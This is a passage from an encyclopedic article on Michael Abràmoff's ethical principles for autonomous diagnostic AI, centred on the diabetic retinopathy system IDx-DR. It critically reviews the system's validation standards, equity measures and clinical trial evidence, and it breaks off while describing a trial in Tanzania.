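# Michael Abràmoff's ethical framework for autonomous AI in healthcare

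## The principles and where they came from

Michael Abràmoff's ethical framework for autonomous AI in healthcare is a set of principles for judging medical software that makes clinical decisions on its own. Abràmoff and his co-authors drew the principles from medical ethics and developed them alongside one product, a system that diagnoses diabetic retinopathy (retinal damage caused by diabetes, which can lead to blindness). In 2018 the system became the first autonomous diagnostic AI authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The framework has since appeared in several versions. Abràmoff and his co-authors want each principle to produce something that a regulator or physician can measure or audit.

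Abràmoff is a retina specialist and computer scientist. He is the Robert C. Watzke professor of ophthalmology at the University of Iowa, with a joint appointment in engineering. In 2010 he founded IDx, now called Digital Diagnostics, and he is its executive chairman. The company's *Leadership* page credits him with 25 issued patents. *Lessons Learned About Autonomous AI* (Abràmoff, Tobey and Char, 2020), which set out the framework's first rules, lists IDx as a funder, along with the National Eye Institute and the charity Research to Prevent Blindness. In *Diagnosing Diabetic Retinopathy With Artificial Intelligence* (Abràmoff, Mortensen and Tava, 2021), he declared himself a founder, consultant, investor and shareholder of the company. He therefore stands to gain if regulators and buyers adopt the standard he helped to write.

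### What the eye system does

Diabetic retinopathy often has no early symptoms, so people with diabetes need regular retinal exams. An exam used to require a separate visit to an eye specialist, and more than half of people with diabetes do not make that visit every year, according to University of Iowa Health Care's *UI-developed technology diagnoses leading cause of blindness*.

The company's system, IDx-DR, moves the exam into a routine appointment. A technician or desk staff member, trained to use the equipment but not to read retinal images, photographs the patient's eyes with a specific camera, the Topcon NW400. The software analyzes the photographs and within minutes reports whether the patient has more than mild diabetic retinopathy. No eye specialist interprets the images first. If the result is positive, the clinic refers the patient to a specialist for further examination and treatment.

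The system is for adults aged 22 or older who have diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy, the only disease it detects. A negative result does not rule out other eye diseases, such as glaucoma, and does not replace a comprehensive eye exam. The first clinic to use the system was a University of Iowa diabetes center in Coralville, which handles about 7,200 patient visits a year.

### Assistive and autonomous AI

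An assistive AI might use the same photographs to highlight suspicious spots for an ophthalmologist, who decides whether the patient has the disease and remains responsible for that decision. An autonomous AI makes the decision itself. In *Foundational Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Utilizing Ophthalmic Images*, Abràmoff, Cunningham and colleagues (2021) assign liability for an assistive system's performance to the clinician and liability for an autonomous system's performance to the developer. Abràmoff, Tobey and Char go further and include the developer's liability in their definition of autonomous AI, which makes a proposal about who should be liable true by definition.

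Abràmoff cares whether a system is called autonomous or assistive. When Ursin and colleagues described IDx-DR in 2021 as "AI-aided" diagnosis, Abràmoff, Mortensen and Tava replied in print that it was fully autonomous and that the company therefore assumed liability for its performance. The distinction may be less sharp in a working clinic, because a physician who has grown used to agreeing with an assistive system may stop checking it. Abràmoff and colleagues compare this danger to pilots' dependence on automation. They suggest that assistive systems may need finer categories, based on how much of the work the human actually does.

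Software of either kind reaches far more people than any clinician can. By the same authors' estimate, a clinician sees 800 to 1,000 different patients a year and no more than 30,000 to 40,000 in a career, while a single AI system could serve hundreds of millions. A fault that produces a wrong result for one patient in a hundred would affect about 400 people over a clinician's long career, but a million people in software used on 100 million patients. A benefit of the same size would multiply in the same way. The main reason to test an autonomous system harder before release is that nobody has the chance to catch its errors before they affect care, as a clinician does with an assistive system.

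A doctor's training and habits may suit the local population especially well, which Abràmoff and colleagues call "vernacular medicine". A single AI system used for everyone may lose that fit, depending on its training data, and serve some groups worse than a local doctor would.

### From six rules to three principles

Abràmoff, Tobey of the law firm DLA Piper, and Char, a Stanford anesthesiologist, reviewed the literature on bioethics and AI and derived evaluation rules in six categories. *Patient outcome* covers whether patients end up better off. *Validation* covers how the developer tests the system, and *reference standard* covers what counts as the right answer in that test. *Design* covers how the software produces its output. *Data usage* covers where patients' data came from and what the developer does with them. *Accountability* covers who bears medical liability.

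They then applied the rules to IDx-DR and concluded that the rules explain its success at the FDA. This is weak support because it rests on one case, from the lead author's own company. *Lessons Learned About Autonomous AI* also records that the rules played a role in discussions with the FDA. If the rules helped to shape the evidence the agency saw, its approval is not an independent test of them. Abràmoff, Mortensen and Tava also claim that the company started from an ethical framework and built the technology to fit, whereas social media companies built first and faced the ethics almost two decades later. The publications they cite for the framework date from 2020 and 2021, after the authorization, so the company's order of events rests on the developers' own account.

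Also in 2020, Char, Abràmoff and Chris Feudtner took a different approach in *Identifying Ethical Considerations for Machine Learning Healthcare Applications*. According to *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence in Medicine*, a review of such frameworks, they followed a medical AI from conception to implementation and described the evaluation and oversight needed at each stage. This approach also helps show where problems enter, and Abràmoff and colleagues later used it to trace bias. Bias can start with the choice of what the AI is for, training data that leave a group out, a trial's exclusion criteria, or a decision to install the finished product mainly in certain places. Any of these problems can go unnoticed if the AI's average accuracy is good. *Considerations for addressing bias in artificial intelligence for health equity* (2023) applies the same approach to a product's whole life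 cycle.

The fullest version of the principles came from a working group on the foundations of ophthalmic AI, which Abràmoff chaired. The Collaborative Community on Ophthalmic Imaging, a forum for regulators, companies, clinicians and patients' groups, set it up in March 2020. Its members included people from the FDA, the Federal Trade Commission, Google Health, Microsoft and Apple. *Foundational Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Using Ophthalmic Images*, the group's first paper, appeared online in the journal *Ophthalmology* on August 31, 2021, and in print in 2022. Three of its thirteen authors (Brad Cunningham, Bakul Patel and Malvina Eydelman) were FDA staff. According to a disclaimer, the paper gives its authors' views and does not represent the FDA's views or policies, so it has no force as regulatory guidance, but it does show what some senior officials were willing to sign.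 The group considered only AI that diagnoses, not AI that prescribes or performs surgery.

The paper bases its ethics on non-maleficence, patient autonomy and equity. These are adapted from the four principles of biomedical ethics that Tom Beauchamp and James Childress set out in 1979. Gorelik, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Ethics of AI in healthcare*, summarize the four as beneficence (acting to improve patients' welfare), non-maleficence (not harming them), respect for autonomy, and justice in distributing the benefits of care. Abràmoff and colleagues replace "justice" with "equity", meaning freedom from bias or favoritism, because "justice" has legal connotations. They also drop beneficence as a separate principle. Their non-maleficence partly covers it, since it includes net benefit as well as safety, and at one point they list beneficence where non-maleficence should be. A system that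 helps many patients and injures a few can look good on net benefit, whereas two separate principles would make the injuries harder to overlook.

The paper places data stewardship under patient autonomy, on the grounds that patients control their data only if they know what the developer does with it. It also places accountability there, although it acknowledges that accountability is not strictly an ethical concern. Gorelik and colleagues, who coded 227 papers on healthcare AI by the four principles, instead put privacy under non-maleficence and accountability under justice. The classification can affect what a developer has to do. Treating privacy as part of autonomy naturally leads to asking the patient's permission, whereas under non-maleficence the developer must guard against leaks even if the patient has consented. Gorelik and colleagues conclude that the four principles cover the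 field, but they selected papers that treat AI as a partner under human oversight, so their result offers only indirect support for applying the principles to autonomous AI.

The AI Healthcare Coalition, an industry group, uses a shorter list. Abràmoff is its executive secretary, and its steering committee includes people from Digital Diagnostics, Hologic and Baxter. It briefs lawmakers and federal agencies on payment, coverage and privacy, according to its page *What We Do*. Its *Ethical Principles for AI in Healthcare* starts from non-maleficence, agency and accountability, and gives five rules that closely track the six of 2020. Under the most specific rule, on design, the software's operations should as far as possible reduce to features that match scientific knowledge of how clinicians think, and not rely on proxies. (Abràmoff's company similarly describes IDx-DR as built on biomarkers,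 the measurable signs of a disease.) Equity is no longer a separate principle, but it is part of the rules on outcome and validation. The liability rule is also weaker than the 2020 definition, since under it developers should bear no undue burden compared with similar entities.

The framework also has a commercial use. *A reimbursement framework for artificial intelligence in healthcare* (2022) argues that payers can reimburse an AI at a sustainable price when its developer has followed an ethical framework and shown the system to be safe and effective. Developers who already meet the framework's rules therefore have a reason to want payers to adopt them.

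### Balancing the principles

Abràmoff and colleagues treat the three principles as axes along which to assess an AI system. The axes overlap. For example, openness about the limits of the training data serves both non-maleficence and patient autonomy, because it protects patients from misuse of the software and helps them decide whether to take part. A change that improves a system on one axis may also set it back on another. Since no system can meet all three principles perfectly, Abràmoff and colleagues make the goal a "Pareto optimum", a term from economics. A design is Pareto optimal when no available alternative serves one principle better without serving another worse.

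Abràmoff and his colleagues use the diabetic eye exam as their example. Equity is a reason to bring the exam to disadvantaged people who now go without it. Non-maleficence requires that the extra exams improve care overall, which they may not do if patients are diagnosed but cannot get treatment. Patient autonomy requires telling patients enough about the AI, its training data and its use of their data for them to decide whether to take part, even if refusing means losing the benefit of the AI.

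Some invented numbers show how far the Pareto test goes. Suppose 1,000 people in a district have the disease.

| Plan | Cases found | Patients treated |
|---|---|---|
| A: hospital with an eye department | 200 | 200 |
| B: community clinics | 600 | 300 |
| C: community clinics, poor referral | 600 | 250 |

Plan C finds as many people as plan B but gets fewer of them treated, so the test eliminates it. Plan B reaches more people than plan A, but whether it also does better on non-maleficence depends on how the 300 patients who are diagnosed but not treated are counted. If only treatment counts, B is better because it treats 300 people to A's 200, and A is eliminated too. If each untreated diagnosis cancels out one treatment, B's net benefit is zero and A's is 200, so neither plan is eliminated. The stakeholders must therefore agree on how to count harm before they can apply the test, and even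 then they may be left with several plans and no way to rank them.

The authors briefly mention a harder case, in which a developer could narrow a gap between groups by adjusting the AI's output for the advantaged patients. They expect this to conflict with non-maleficence and patient autonomy. Suppose the adjustment makes the results worse for those patients and helps nobody else. An economist's Pareto test, which compares outcomes for people, would reject it because some have lost and none have gained. A test that compares principles would accept it because equity, measured as the gap between groups, has improved.

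Abràmoff and colleagues accept that bioethical analysis cannot prescribe the right balance, and they leave the choice to "all stakeholders", including patients, clinicians, developers, regulators and payers. They offer no procedure for resolving disagreements between these groups. They do suggest methods for the narrower question of how accurate an AI must be to pass its trial, such as expert panels and structured surveys of patients' preferences. But experts can still agree on an unusable standard. In a survey about a test for strep throat in children, 80% of pediatricians wanted it to catch at least 95% of cases, which no feasible test could do.

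Without a procedure, much of the balancing falls to the developer, who chooses the design, and the regulator, who decides what evidence is enough. The framework is more useful once someone has made the choice, because outsiders can then judge the system by the following kinds of evidence.

| Principle | Worry it answers | Evidence it calls for |
|---|---|---|
| Non-maleficence | The AI harms patients or brings them no real benefit | A preregistered trial (protocol and analysis fixed in advance) that checks the AI against patients' outcomes or a standard that predicts them; monitoring after release |
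| Patient autonomy | Companies use data without patients' knowledge; nobody answers for harm | Records that trace data to patients' authorization; auditable security controls; clear terms of liability |
| Equity | The AI works less well for some groups, or never reaches them | Accuracy by race, ethnicity, sex and age; the share of all cases in the population that the AI finds |

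## What evidence of safety and equity the framework asks for

For non-maleficence, Abràmoff and colleagues start with the software itself, before any patient enters a trial. The more people can find out about how a system works, the better their chance of catching a fault before it harms someone. The authors distinguish three kinds of insight:

- *Transparency* concerns the system in general. The clinician should know what images it needs, what kinds of patients supplied its training data, how it gets from image to result, and where its limits lie.
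- *Explainability* concerns the result for one patient. The clinician should be able to relate it to medical practice, which is easier with a known lesion than with a severity score on a scale that nobody has validated.
- *Validability* matters mostly to engineers and regulators. It is the extent to which they can check the system's soundness by inspecting its code, hardware and training data, without a clinical study.

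Cloud server hardware varies in how it rounds numbers, so the same code may give different results on different machines. The authors suggest testing the servers in advance or restricting which ones the software may run on.

### Black boxes and lesion detectors

A black-box system learns to diagnose directly from labeled images, and its developers cannot list the features it relies on. A detector-based system first looks for lesions that ophthalmologists already recognize, such as small hemorrhages, and bases its diagnosis on what it finds. An inspector can check each of these detectors separately but has little to examine in a black box.

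Abràmoff and colleagues say that black boxes are more prone to unexpected, catastrophic failures. The two studies they cite are about adversarial images, which are altered to mislead the software. These studies expose a weakness but do not show how often black boxes fail on ordinary patients. Abràmoff and colleagues also argue that bias is harder to anticipate in a black box. *Considerations for addressing bias in artificial intelligence for health equity* suggests building in assumptions about disease that hold for every race, so that the software does not have to learn everything from possibly biased data. However, a system limited to known lesions may miss other useful signs.

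Evans, Wenner and Cohen (2022), in *Emerging Ethical Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Ophthalmology*, also treat transparency as a pressing issue, but they think the benefits of an AI can sometimes outweigh the need for transparency. Their example is retinopathy of prematurity, an eye disease of premature babies and a leading cause of childhood blindness. Screening works, but many places lack the money and staff for it. According to the 2026 review *Current Trends in AI and Eye Disease Diagnostics*, software that explains a black-box model's results afterward gives some insight into the model but does not establish whether it is reliable.

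### What counts as the right answer

A trial marks each AI result right or wrong against a reference standard, so any error in the standard distorts the AI's score. Abràmoff and colleagues rank reference standards in four levels.

| Level | Source of the right answer | Validated against patients' outcomes? |
|---|---|---|
| I | Patients' outcomes themselves, a prognostic standard graded by an independent reading center, or a biomarker | Yes |
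| II | An independent reading center that publishes how consistent its grading is | No |
| III | Several independent experts who vote or settle their differences, using the same type of image as the AI | No |
| IV | Anything else, such as a single reader or non-experts | No |

A reading center employs trained graders who follow a fixed protocol. A prognostic standard is a set of disease grades that earlier research has linked to patients' later outcomes. For diabetic retinopathy, the main one is the severity scale from the Early Treatment Diabetic Retinopathy Study. An untreated patient at the grade where the company's AI should report disease has an estimated risk of about 18.5% of reaching the advanced, proliferative stage or worse within three years (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2024, *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system*).

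Outcomes such as loss of vision matter most to patients, but in chronic diseases they can take years to appear. They also depend on treatment decisions that the AI does not make, so an AI could diagnose correctly and still look useless if the patient is then treated poorly. A prognostic standard avoids this problem.

Abràmoff distrusts clinicians' opinions as a standard because clinicians are inconsistent. In studies he and his colleagues cite, different clinicians evaluate the same patient differently in 30–50% of cases, and the same clinician disagrees with their own earlier evaluation in 20–30%. Clinicians from different regions differ in up to 50% of cases, and diagnostic habits change from one generation to the next. In two studies, from 1993 and 2002, ophthalmologists doing the diabetic eye exam found only 33% or 34% of the cases of disease. Studies that old are weak evidence of how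 well ophthalmologists do today.

The choice of level can change a system's score considerably. Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues tested a version of the company's AI that uses a cheaper handheld camera and compared its results with two standards from the Wisconsin Reading Center. The AI caught 97.3% of diseased eyes under the Level II standard, for which graders looked at the same handheld photographs as the AI. It caught only 79.6% under the Level I standard, for which graders used wider stereo photographs and scans of the retina's layers.

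The handheld camera photographs a smaller part of the retina at lower contrast, so some disease was not visible in its images. Among 60 eyes with sight-threatening disease, the AI missed 14. The graders missed the same 14 when they saw only the handheld photographs, so a trial with only the Level II standard would have counted those misses as correct results. The graders did worse than the AI overall, finding 67.2% of diseased eyes from these photographs.

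Level I is not always possible. To reach it for retinopathy of prematurity, researchers might have to leave some treatable babies untreated and see which ones lost their sight. Abràmoff and colleagues consider this unethical and accept Level II, as clinicians in the field already do. They expect riskier uses to need stronger standards, but they leave regulators to decide which level each use requires.

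### Setting the pass marks

Before the trial, someone must also decide what sensitivity and specificity the AI has to reach. One method is to match an existing test. For example, patients whose result on a new test for pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lung) is negative should have less than a 3% risk of a clot over the next three months, because that is the risk after a negative angiogram, the established test. For the diabetic eye exam, the same method would require only a very low sensitivity if ophthalmologists really do miss two-thirds of cases.

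The Youden index, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, is one formula that can help to compare possible pass marks, but it ignores both the harm of each error and how common the disease is. A test with 90% sensitivity and 80% specificity scores 0.7, and so does a test with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity. Among 1,000 people, 100 of whom have the disease, the first test misses 10 cases and raises 180 false alarms, while the second misses 20 and raises 90. The first is better only if missing a case is more than nine times as bad as a false alarm. If 300 of the 1,000 people have the disease, that figure drops to about 2.3.

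Abràmoff and colleagues suggest estimating the harm of each kind of error from the literature, and working out how different combinations of sensitivity and specificity would affect patients, before an expert panel sets the minimum for each measure. For mammography, experts have used a modified Angoff approach, a method from educational testing in which judges estimate how a barely competent candidate would perform. Abràmoff and colleagues report the minimums for the 2018 trial of IDx-DR, 85% sensitivity and 82.5% specificity, but don't show how anyone weighed missed cases against false alarms.

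### Accuracy studies instead of randomized trials

A randomized trial could test directly whether an autonomous AI improves patients' health, but Abràmoff and colleagues see an ethical problem with such a trial. In the AI group, the AI's result alone would have to determine each patient's care, because if clinicians could overrule it, the trial would measure clinicians and AI together. Patients whom the AI wrongly cleared would go untreated, and the investigators would learn of the mistakes only at the end of the trial.

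Their alternative is to infer the benefit from separate pieces of evidence. For diabetic retinopathy, earlier studies have shown which grades of disease threaten sight and that treatment helps. If an accuracy study shows that the AI identifies those grades correctly, using it should protect patients' sight. The argument is reasonable, but it holds only if the patients the AI finds are treated.

Many people referred by AI screening may not see a specialist. *The AI-Augmented Ophthalmologist for chronic ocular diseases*, a 2026 review, describes AI screening of 827 people in Rwanda. The AI had 92% sensitivity, but only 53.4% of the people referred for diabetic retinopathy went to their appointment. If referred people who had the disease attended at the same rate, only about 49% of the cases among those screened reached a specialist. The review also reports that 51.5% of patients attended when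 they got the AI's result immediately, compared with 39.6% when they had to wait for a human grader. AI may therefore improve follow-up as well as detection, but an accuracy study would not measure the missed appointments or the improvement in attendance.

The ethical objection still allows some randomized trials. For example, researchers could randomly assign clinics to offer either the AI exam or the usual referral to an eye specialist, then count how many patients received treatment. Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues themselves cite randomized trials in which autonomous AI improved access to the exam.

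### Testing the AI in a working clinic

Abràmoff and colleagues want trials to include as much of the real workflow as possible, and mammography shows why. The FDA had cleared an assistive AI for breast cancer screening after a study found it highly accurate compared with radiologists. In 2007, Joshua Fenton and colleagues retrospectively compared women whose radiologists had used the AI with women whose radiologists had not. According to Abràmoff and colleagues, outcomes were worse with the AI. Fenton's study measured screening performance, so this does not mean that more women died. The study was also not randomized, so other differences between the groups could have contributed. Still, it is a good reason not to assume that accurate software will improve a clinician's decisions.

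An autonomous AI works without a radiologist, but it still depends on staff to take usable photographs. In the handheld-camera trial, the AI could give a result for 90.6% of eyes. When Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues counted every eye with unusable images as an error, sensitivity fell from 79.6% to 64.5%. In practice, the system refers these patients to an eye specialist, which protects them if they go but takes up some of the time the AI is meant to save.

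### Changes after approval

A trial tests one version of the software. Developers can "lock" that version so it stays the same in use, or let the AI keep learning from new patients. A locked system is easier to validate, but developers will still want to improve it, and a full trial for every update would be expensive.

Abràmoff and colleagues propose lighter tests for smaller changes. If an update should not affect results, the developer can check that the old and new versions give identical outputs. For a new camera, the developer can use the old version's results as the reference standard. This takes little effort, but it treats the old version's mistakes as correct.

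For larger changes, the developer can rerun the original trial on the new software. An independent third party holds the patients' images and the right answers in escrow and records every use, so the developer cannot secretly train the AI on them.

Reusing the same data causes overfitting, in which the software comes to suit those patients better than patients in general. Escrow does not remove this risk, because the developer learns something about the data from each result. If a developer tests 20 new versions that are no better than the old one, and each independently has a 5% chance of passing by luck, there is a 64% chance that at least one will pass. Abràmoff and colleagues therefore want to limit reuse and, where possible, add new patients.

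The FDA now allows developers to get some device changes approved in advance. Under FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a developer describes the planned changes, how it will test them and what effects they may have. If the agency accepts the plan, the developer can make those changes without a new submission for each one. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, note that some modifications still require a new submission. Healthcare Dive reported that changes must also stay within the device's intended use, so a developer could not use a plan to turn a test for diabetic retinopathy into one for macular degeneration.

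The FDA's concerns about test data resemble Abràmoff's. In an earlier draft of the guidance, summarized by RegDesk, the agency asked developers how they would keep test data separate during retraining and prevent bias from repeated use. It let them choose the method, whereas under escrow an outsider holds the data. In the December 2024 version, the FDA said that test data should generally come from different sites than the training data, according to the law firm King & Spalding. As of November 2024, the FDA had authorized change plans but no AI that keeps adapting in use.

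The FDA's broader guidance on managing AI devices throughout their life was still a draft in October 2026. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that finishing it is a priority for fiscal year 2027. The FDA (2026) is also consulting on medical devices that use generative AI. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the agency's discussion paper bases risk on how independently a device acts and how serious a wrong output would be. Abràmoff and colleagues likewise want the evidence to match the AI's autonomy and the consequences of a missed diagnosis.

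### Counting people who never take the test

Sensitivity covers only the people who take a test. For equity, Abràmoff and colleagues add population achieved sensitivity (PAS), the share of all cases in a population that the test finds:

PAS = s·c·p1 / (c·p1 + (1 − c)·p2)

Here s is the test's sensitivity, c is the share of people who take it, and p1 and p2 are the shares of tested and untested people who have the disease. The formula divides the cases found by all cases. If the disease is equally common in both groups, it reduces to s·c, so a test with 85% sensitivity that reaches 15% of people finds about 13% of cases.

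The result is worse if the disease is more common among people who don't get tested. Suppose 20% of tested people and 30% of untested people have it. In a population of 1,000, the 150 people tested include 30 cases, and the test finds about 26 of them. The other 850 people include 255 cases, so the test finds only about 9% of all 285 cases. In practice, p2 is hard to know because nobody has examined the people it describes.

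In a 2024 article for the magazine Retina Today, Abràmoff calls people who rarely or never get proper eye care "invisible populations". He says only 15.3% of American adults with diabetes who should have a yearly eye exam get one. When so few people are tested, reaching more of them can do far more good than making the test slightly more sensitive.

Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues use this reasoning to defend the handheld-camera system. Its sensitivity per patient was 81.5%, compared with 87.2% for the original tabletop system in its own trial. The handheld system will find more cases overall if at least 7% more people use it (87.2 ÷ 81.5 ≈ 1.07). Abràmoff and colleagues expect a far larger increase because clinics already own thousands of the cameras. But those clinics use them with human graders and may not adopt the AI. It may also be unfair if poorer clinics get the less sensitive test,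 although many of their patients would otherwise get no exam. PAS does not count false alarms, which increase as more people take the test.

PAS has a more basic weakness as a measure of equity. Suppose two groups are the same size, the disease is equally common in both, and a test has 85% sensitivity.

| | Uptake in group 1 | Uptake in group 2 | Cases found in group 1 | Cases found in group 2 | PAS for everyone |
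|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 40% | 40% | 34% | 34% | 34% |
| After | 80% | 20% | 68% | 17% | 42.5% |

PAS for the whole population rises from 34% to 42.5%, but group 2 is worse off, and a gap of 51 percentage points has opened between the groups. PAS should be reported separately for each group, because a developer or health system that reported only the overall figure could present this as progress on equity.

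### Bias across a product's life

*Considerations for addressing bias in artificial intelligence for health equity* calls for results by group. It also considers sources of bias in each of the six phases the FDA uses to describe a device's life.

| Phase | Example of how bias can enter |
|---|---|
| Conception | The developer plans an AI around people with good access to care, then offers it for screening whole communities |
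| Design | The device demands skills or time that some clinics cannot spare |
| Development | Clinicians' biased diagnoses serve as the right answers in the training data |
| Validation | The trial leaves out clinics without trained operators, where disadvantaged patients may be more likely to go |
| Access | Clinics cannot afford the device, or patients cannot afford the copayment |
| Monitoring | Some groups are less likely to follow through to treatment, which distorts assessments of the device |

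Removing bias in one phase does not prevent it from entering in the next. One of the framework's examples is a widely used AI that was supposed to identify patients who needed extra help but instead predicted their healthcare costs. As a result, Black patients received care similar to that of healthier White patients. Checking how accurately the software predicted costs would not have revealed the problem, because the mistake was predicting costs instead of need.

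The framework may have some influence at the FDA, since Michelle Tarver, who co-wrote it, now directs the agency's device center. But it does not specify how large a gap between groups is acceptable, and it leaves stakeholders to decide which biases to correct.

A small trial can also miss a gap between groups. Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues found no statistically significant difference by race, ethnicity or sex in the handheld-camera trial and concluded that there was no sign of bias. The differences between men and women came close to the usual cutoff of 0.05, with p-values of 0.066 for sensitivity and 0.057 for specificity. Of the participants with fully analyzable results, 221 had the disease and about 17% were Black. If that percentage also held among those with the disease, only about 38 of them were Black. With so few people, a measured sensitivity of 80% has a margin of error of about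 13 percentage points either way, so the trial could easily have missed a gap of 10 points.

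## What clinical trials and expert panels have found

### The 2018 accuracy trial

The main evidence for non-maleficence is the trial behind the FDA's authorization. In *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018) enrolled 900 adults with diabetes and no known retinopathy to test IDx-DR at ten US primary care practices between January and July 2017. IDx paid for the trial, and the FDA advised on its design and endpoints. The investigators registered the trial on ClinicalTrials.gov and fixed the analysis in advance. A contractor locked the software and held the images in escrow, so the company could not access them until the data were final.

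After four hours of training, staff who had never photographed an eye took the pictures for the AI. Certified photographers then took wider stereo photographs and retinal scans of the same patients. Three readers at the Wisconsin reading center graded the photographs on the severity scale that predicts later disease, so the trial compared the AI with a Level I reference standard. Partway through, the investigators began recruiting people with poorly controlled blood sugar to get enough cases, and they corrected the specificity figure for this.

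Of the 819 participants with complete results, 198 had more than mild disease. The AI detected it in 173 of them, including all 16 people with the advanced, proliferative stage, and correctly gave negative results for 556 of the other 621. After statistical adjustment, sensitivity was 87.2% and specificity 90.7%, above the endpoints of 85% and 82.5%.

However, the statistical test only had to rule out a sensitivity below 75% and a specificity below 77.5%. The 95% confidence interval for sensitivity runs from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the true figure could be under 85%. Specificity is less likely to fall short, since its interval starts at 88.3%. Abràmoff and colleagues' 2024 study of the handheld-camera version gives the FDA's thresholds as 80% for both measures, which doesn't match the 2018 paper.

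An almost identical version of the software had detected 97% of cases in a laboratory dataset. The investigators attributed the drop to a stricter reference standard, less experienced photographers and a less selected group of patients. The difference supports the framework's requirement for testing in working clinics.

The AI could not give a result for 33 of the 852 people whom the reading center had graded, and 10 of those 33 had the disease. If those 10 count as missed cases, sensitivity falls to about 83%. Another 40 people had no complete grading. Assuming the AI was wrong about all of them would lower sensitivity to 80.7%.

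To assess equity, Abràmoff and colleagues tested whether accuracy varied by sex, race or ethnicity and found no significant effect. But these tests excluded everyone without a complete result, including 34 of the 265 Black participants who completed all procedures (13%) and 34 of the 557 White participants who did so (6%). The paper reports no significant difference by race between people with and without complete results, yet directly comparing Black and White participants gives a p-value of about 0.001. The published figures do not show whether the AI result or the reference grading was missing more often for Black participants.

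The FDA authorized the system in April 2018, four months before the paper appeared, through its De Novo pathway for new kinds of low- or moderate-risk devices. According to the review *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*, the manufacturer now reports that more than 1,000 clinics have the system.

The trial measured accuracy, so it could not show whether patients went on to get treatment or kept their sight. It also could not show whether the AI was better than an ophthalmologist, because no ophthalmologist examined the participants for comparison. The 2018 paper uses earlier studies for that comparison. Ophthalmologists found about a third of cases in two of them and 73% in another, which the 2024 paper leaves out. The AI's lead is more than 50 percentage points over the first figure and 14 over the second.

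An ophthalmologist would also look for other diseases, which the AI was not designed to find. The AI did not flag 6 of 11 people with an enlarged optic cup (a possible sign of glaucoma) or 13 of 26 with possible signs of macular degeneration.

### Randomized trials of access

The ACCESS trial tested whether offering young people an AI eye exam during a diabetes appointment gets more of them examined. This matters for equity because poorer and minority patients are more likely to miss the exam. Wolf, Channa and colleagues reported the trial in *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth* (2024). They enrolled 164 people aged 8 to 21 at two Johns Hopkins sites in Baltimore, none of whom had had an eye exam in the previous six months. They gave half of them the AI exam on the spot and referred the others to an eye care provider, with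 a scripted explanation and a handout on how to get the exam.

All 81 people in the AI group completed the exam, compared with 18 of 82 (22%) in the referral group within six months. A completion rate near 100% was likely in the AI group because people took the ten-minute exam at the same visit where they had just agreed to join the study. That convenience is also the AI's real advantage, so the comparison is fair for patients who come to a diabetes clinic, but it provides little evidence about those who don't.

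Wolf and colleagues report that 64% of the people whom the AI had flagged (16 of 25) saw an eye care provider, compared with 22% of all the people referred for a routine exam (18 of 82). This result is weaker than it looks, because people who have just heard that they have an eye disease have a stronger reason to go. Counting everyone in each group, 20% of the AI group and 22% of the referral group saw a provider.

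The AI group may still have made better use of those visits, because none of the 18 people examined in the referral group had the disease. But about 15 of the 25 patients the AI flagged probably did not have it either, based on a retina specialist's review of the AI group's photographs, which put the AI's sensitivity at 100% and its specificity at 78.9%. One specialist's reading is a Level IV standard, the weakest in the framework. The FDA has not authorized the system for patients this young.

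Access also depends on how many patients a clinic can handle. *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases real-world specialist clinic productivity in a cluster-randomized trial* (Abramoff, Whitestone and colleagues, 2023) reports a trial at a clinic in Bangladesh with three specialists and more patients than they could see. The researchers randomized 105 clinic days. Eligible patients with diabetes took the AI exam on all of them, but the clinic used the results on only 51. On those 51 days, patients whom the AI cleared finished their visit without seeing a specialist, and other patients took their places.

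Completed visits by patients with diabetes rose from 1.14 per specialist hour on days without the AI to 1.59 on days with it, an increase of 40%. The specialists themselves did not see these patients any faster. Without the 331 visits that the AI completed alone, the figure is 1.12 per hour on both kinds of day. The patients the AI sent on to the specialists had more complicated conditions. Even so, the clinic did not schedule more treatments for diabetic eye disease (0.61 a day with the AI and 0.70 without, a difference well within chance).

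The trial let the AI send patients home on its decision alone. Abràmoff's 2021 framework paper gave this as an ethical objection to randomized trials that measure patients' health. The objection is weaker when an earlier accuracy trial has shown roughly how often the AI is wrong.

### When access and accuracy pull apart

The handheld-camera version was a response to slow adoption of the tabletop system in clinics serving poor, rural and minority patients. Abràmoff and colleagues attributed the slow adoption to the tabletop system's cost, the space it needs and the work it adds. Digital Diagnostics funded their study of the handheld version, which enrolled 626 people at eight primary care sites.

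The AI missed 14 eyes with sight-threatening disease, mainly because of the camera's narrower view. Twelve of them had macular edema, a swelling at the center of the retina. The authors stress that none of the 14 had symptoms of vision loss or qualified for immediate treatment. Under the guideline quoted in the 2018 paper, however, patients in this category should be evaluated immediately. A patient the AI clears may wait another year for that evaluation, unless disease in the other eye triggers a referral.

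The paper's break-even figure, 7% more people using the handheld version, covers all disease above the mild stage. For sight-threatening disease, the tabletop system caught 47 of 51 people in its trial, while the handheld version caught 46 of 60 eyes. By those figures, about 20% more people would have to use the handheld version to break even, but this is a rough estimate because one result is per person and the other is per eye.

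If uptake rises by more than that, the population as a whole will gain, but a patient whose clinic would otherwise have bought the tabletop system will get a worse test. Equity favors the handheld version, but non-maleficence counts against it for that patient. The study did not test whether the handheld version improves access, as its authors acknowledge.

### Evidence from other groups

In October 2026 the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine announced the results of a randomized trial in Tanzania, in *AI screening helps more people with diabetes access sight-saving eye care*. The paper appeared in The Lancet Global Health. Charities funded the trial, which tested a rival system, SELENA+ from the company EyRIS. It included 2,378 people at 24 hospitals. Half got the AI's result immediately, with face-to-face counseling. The others had their photographs graded by a person at a hospital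 and heard the result later by phone.

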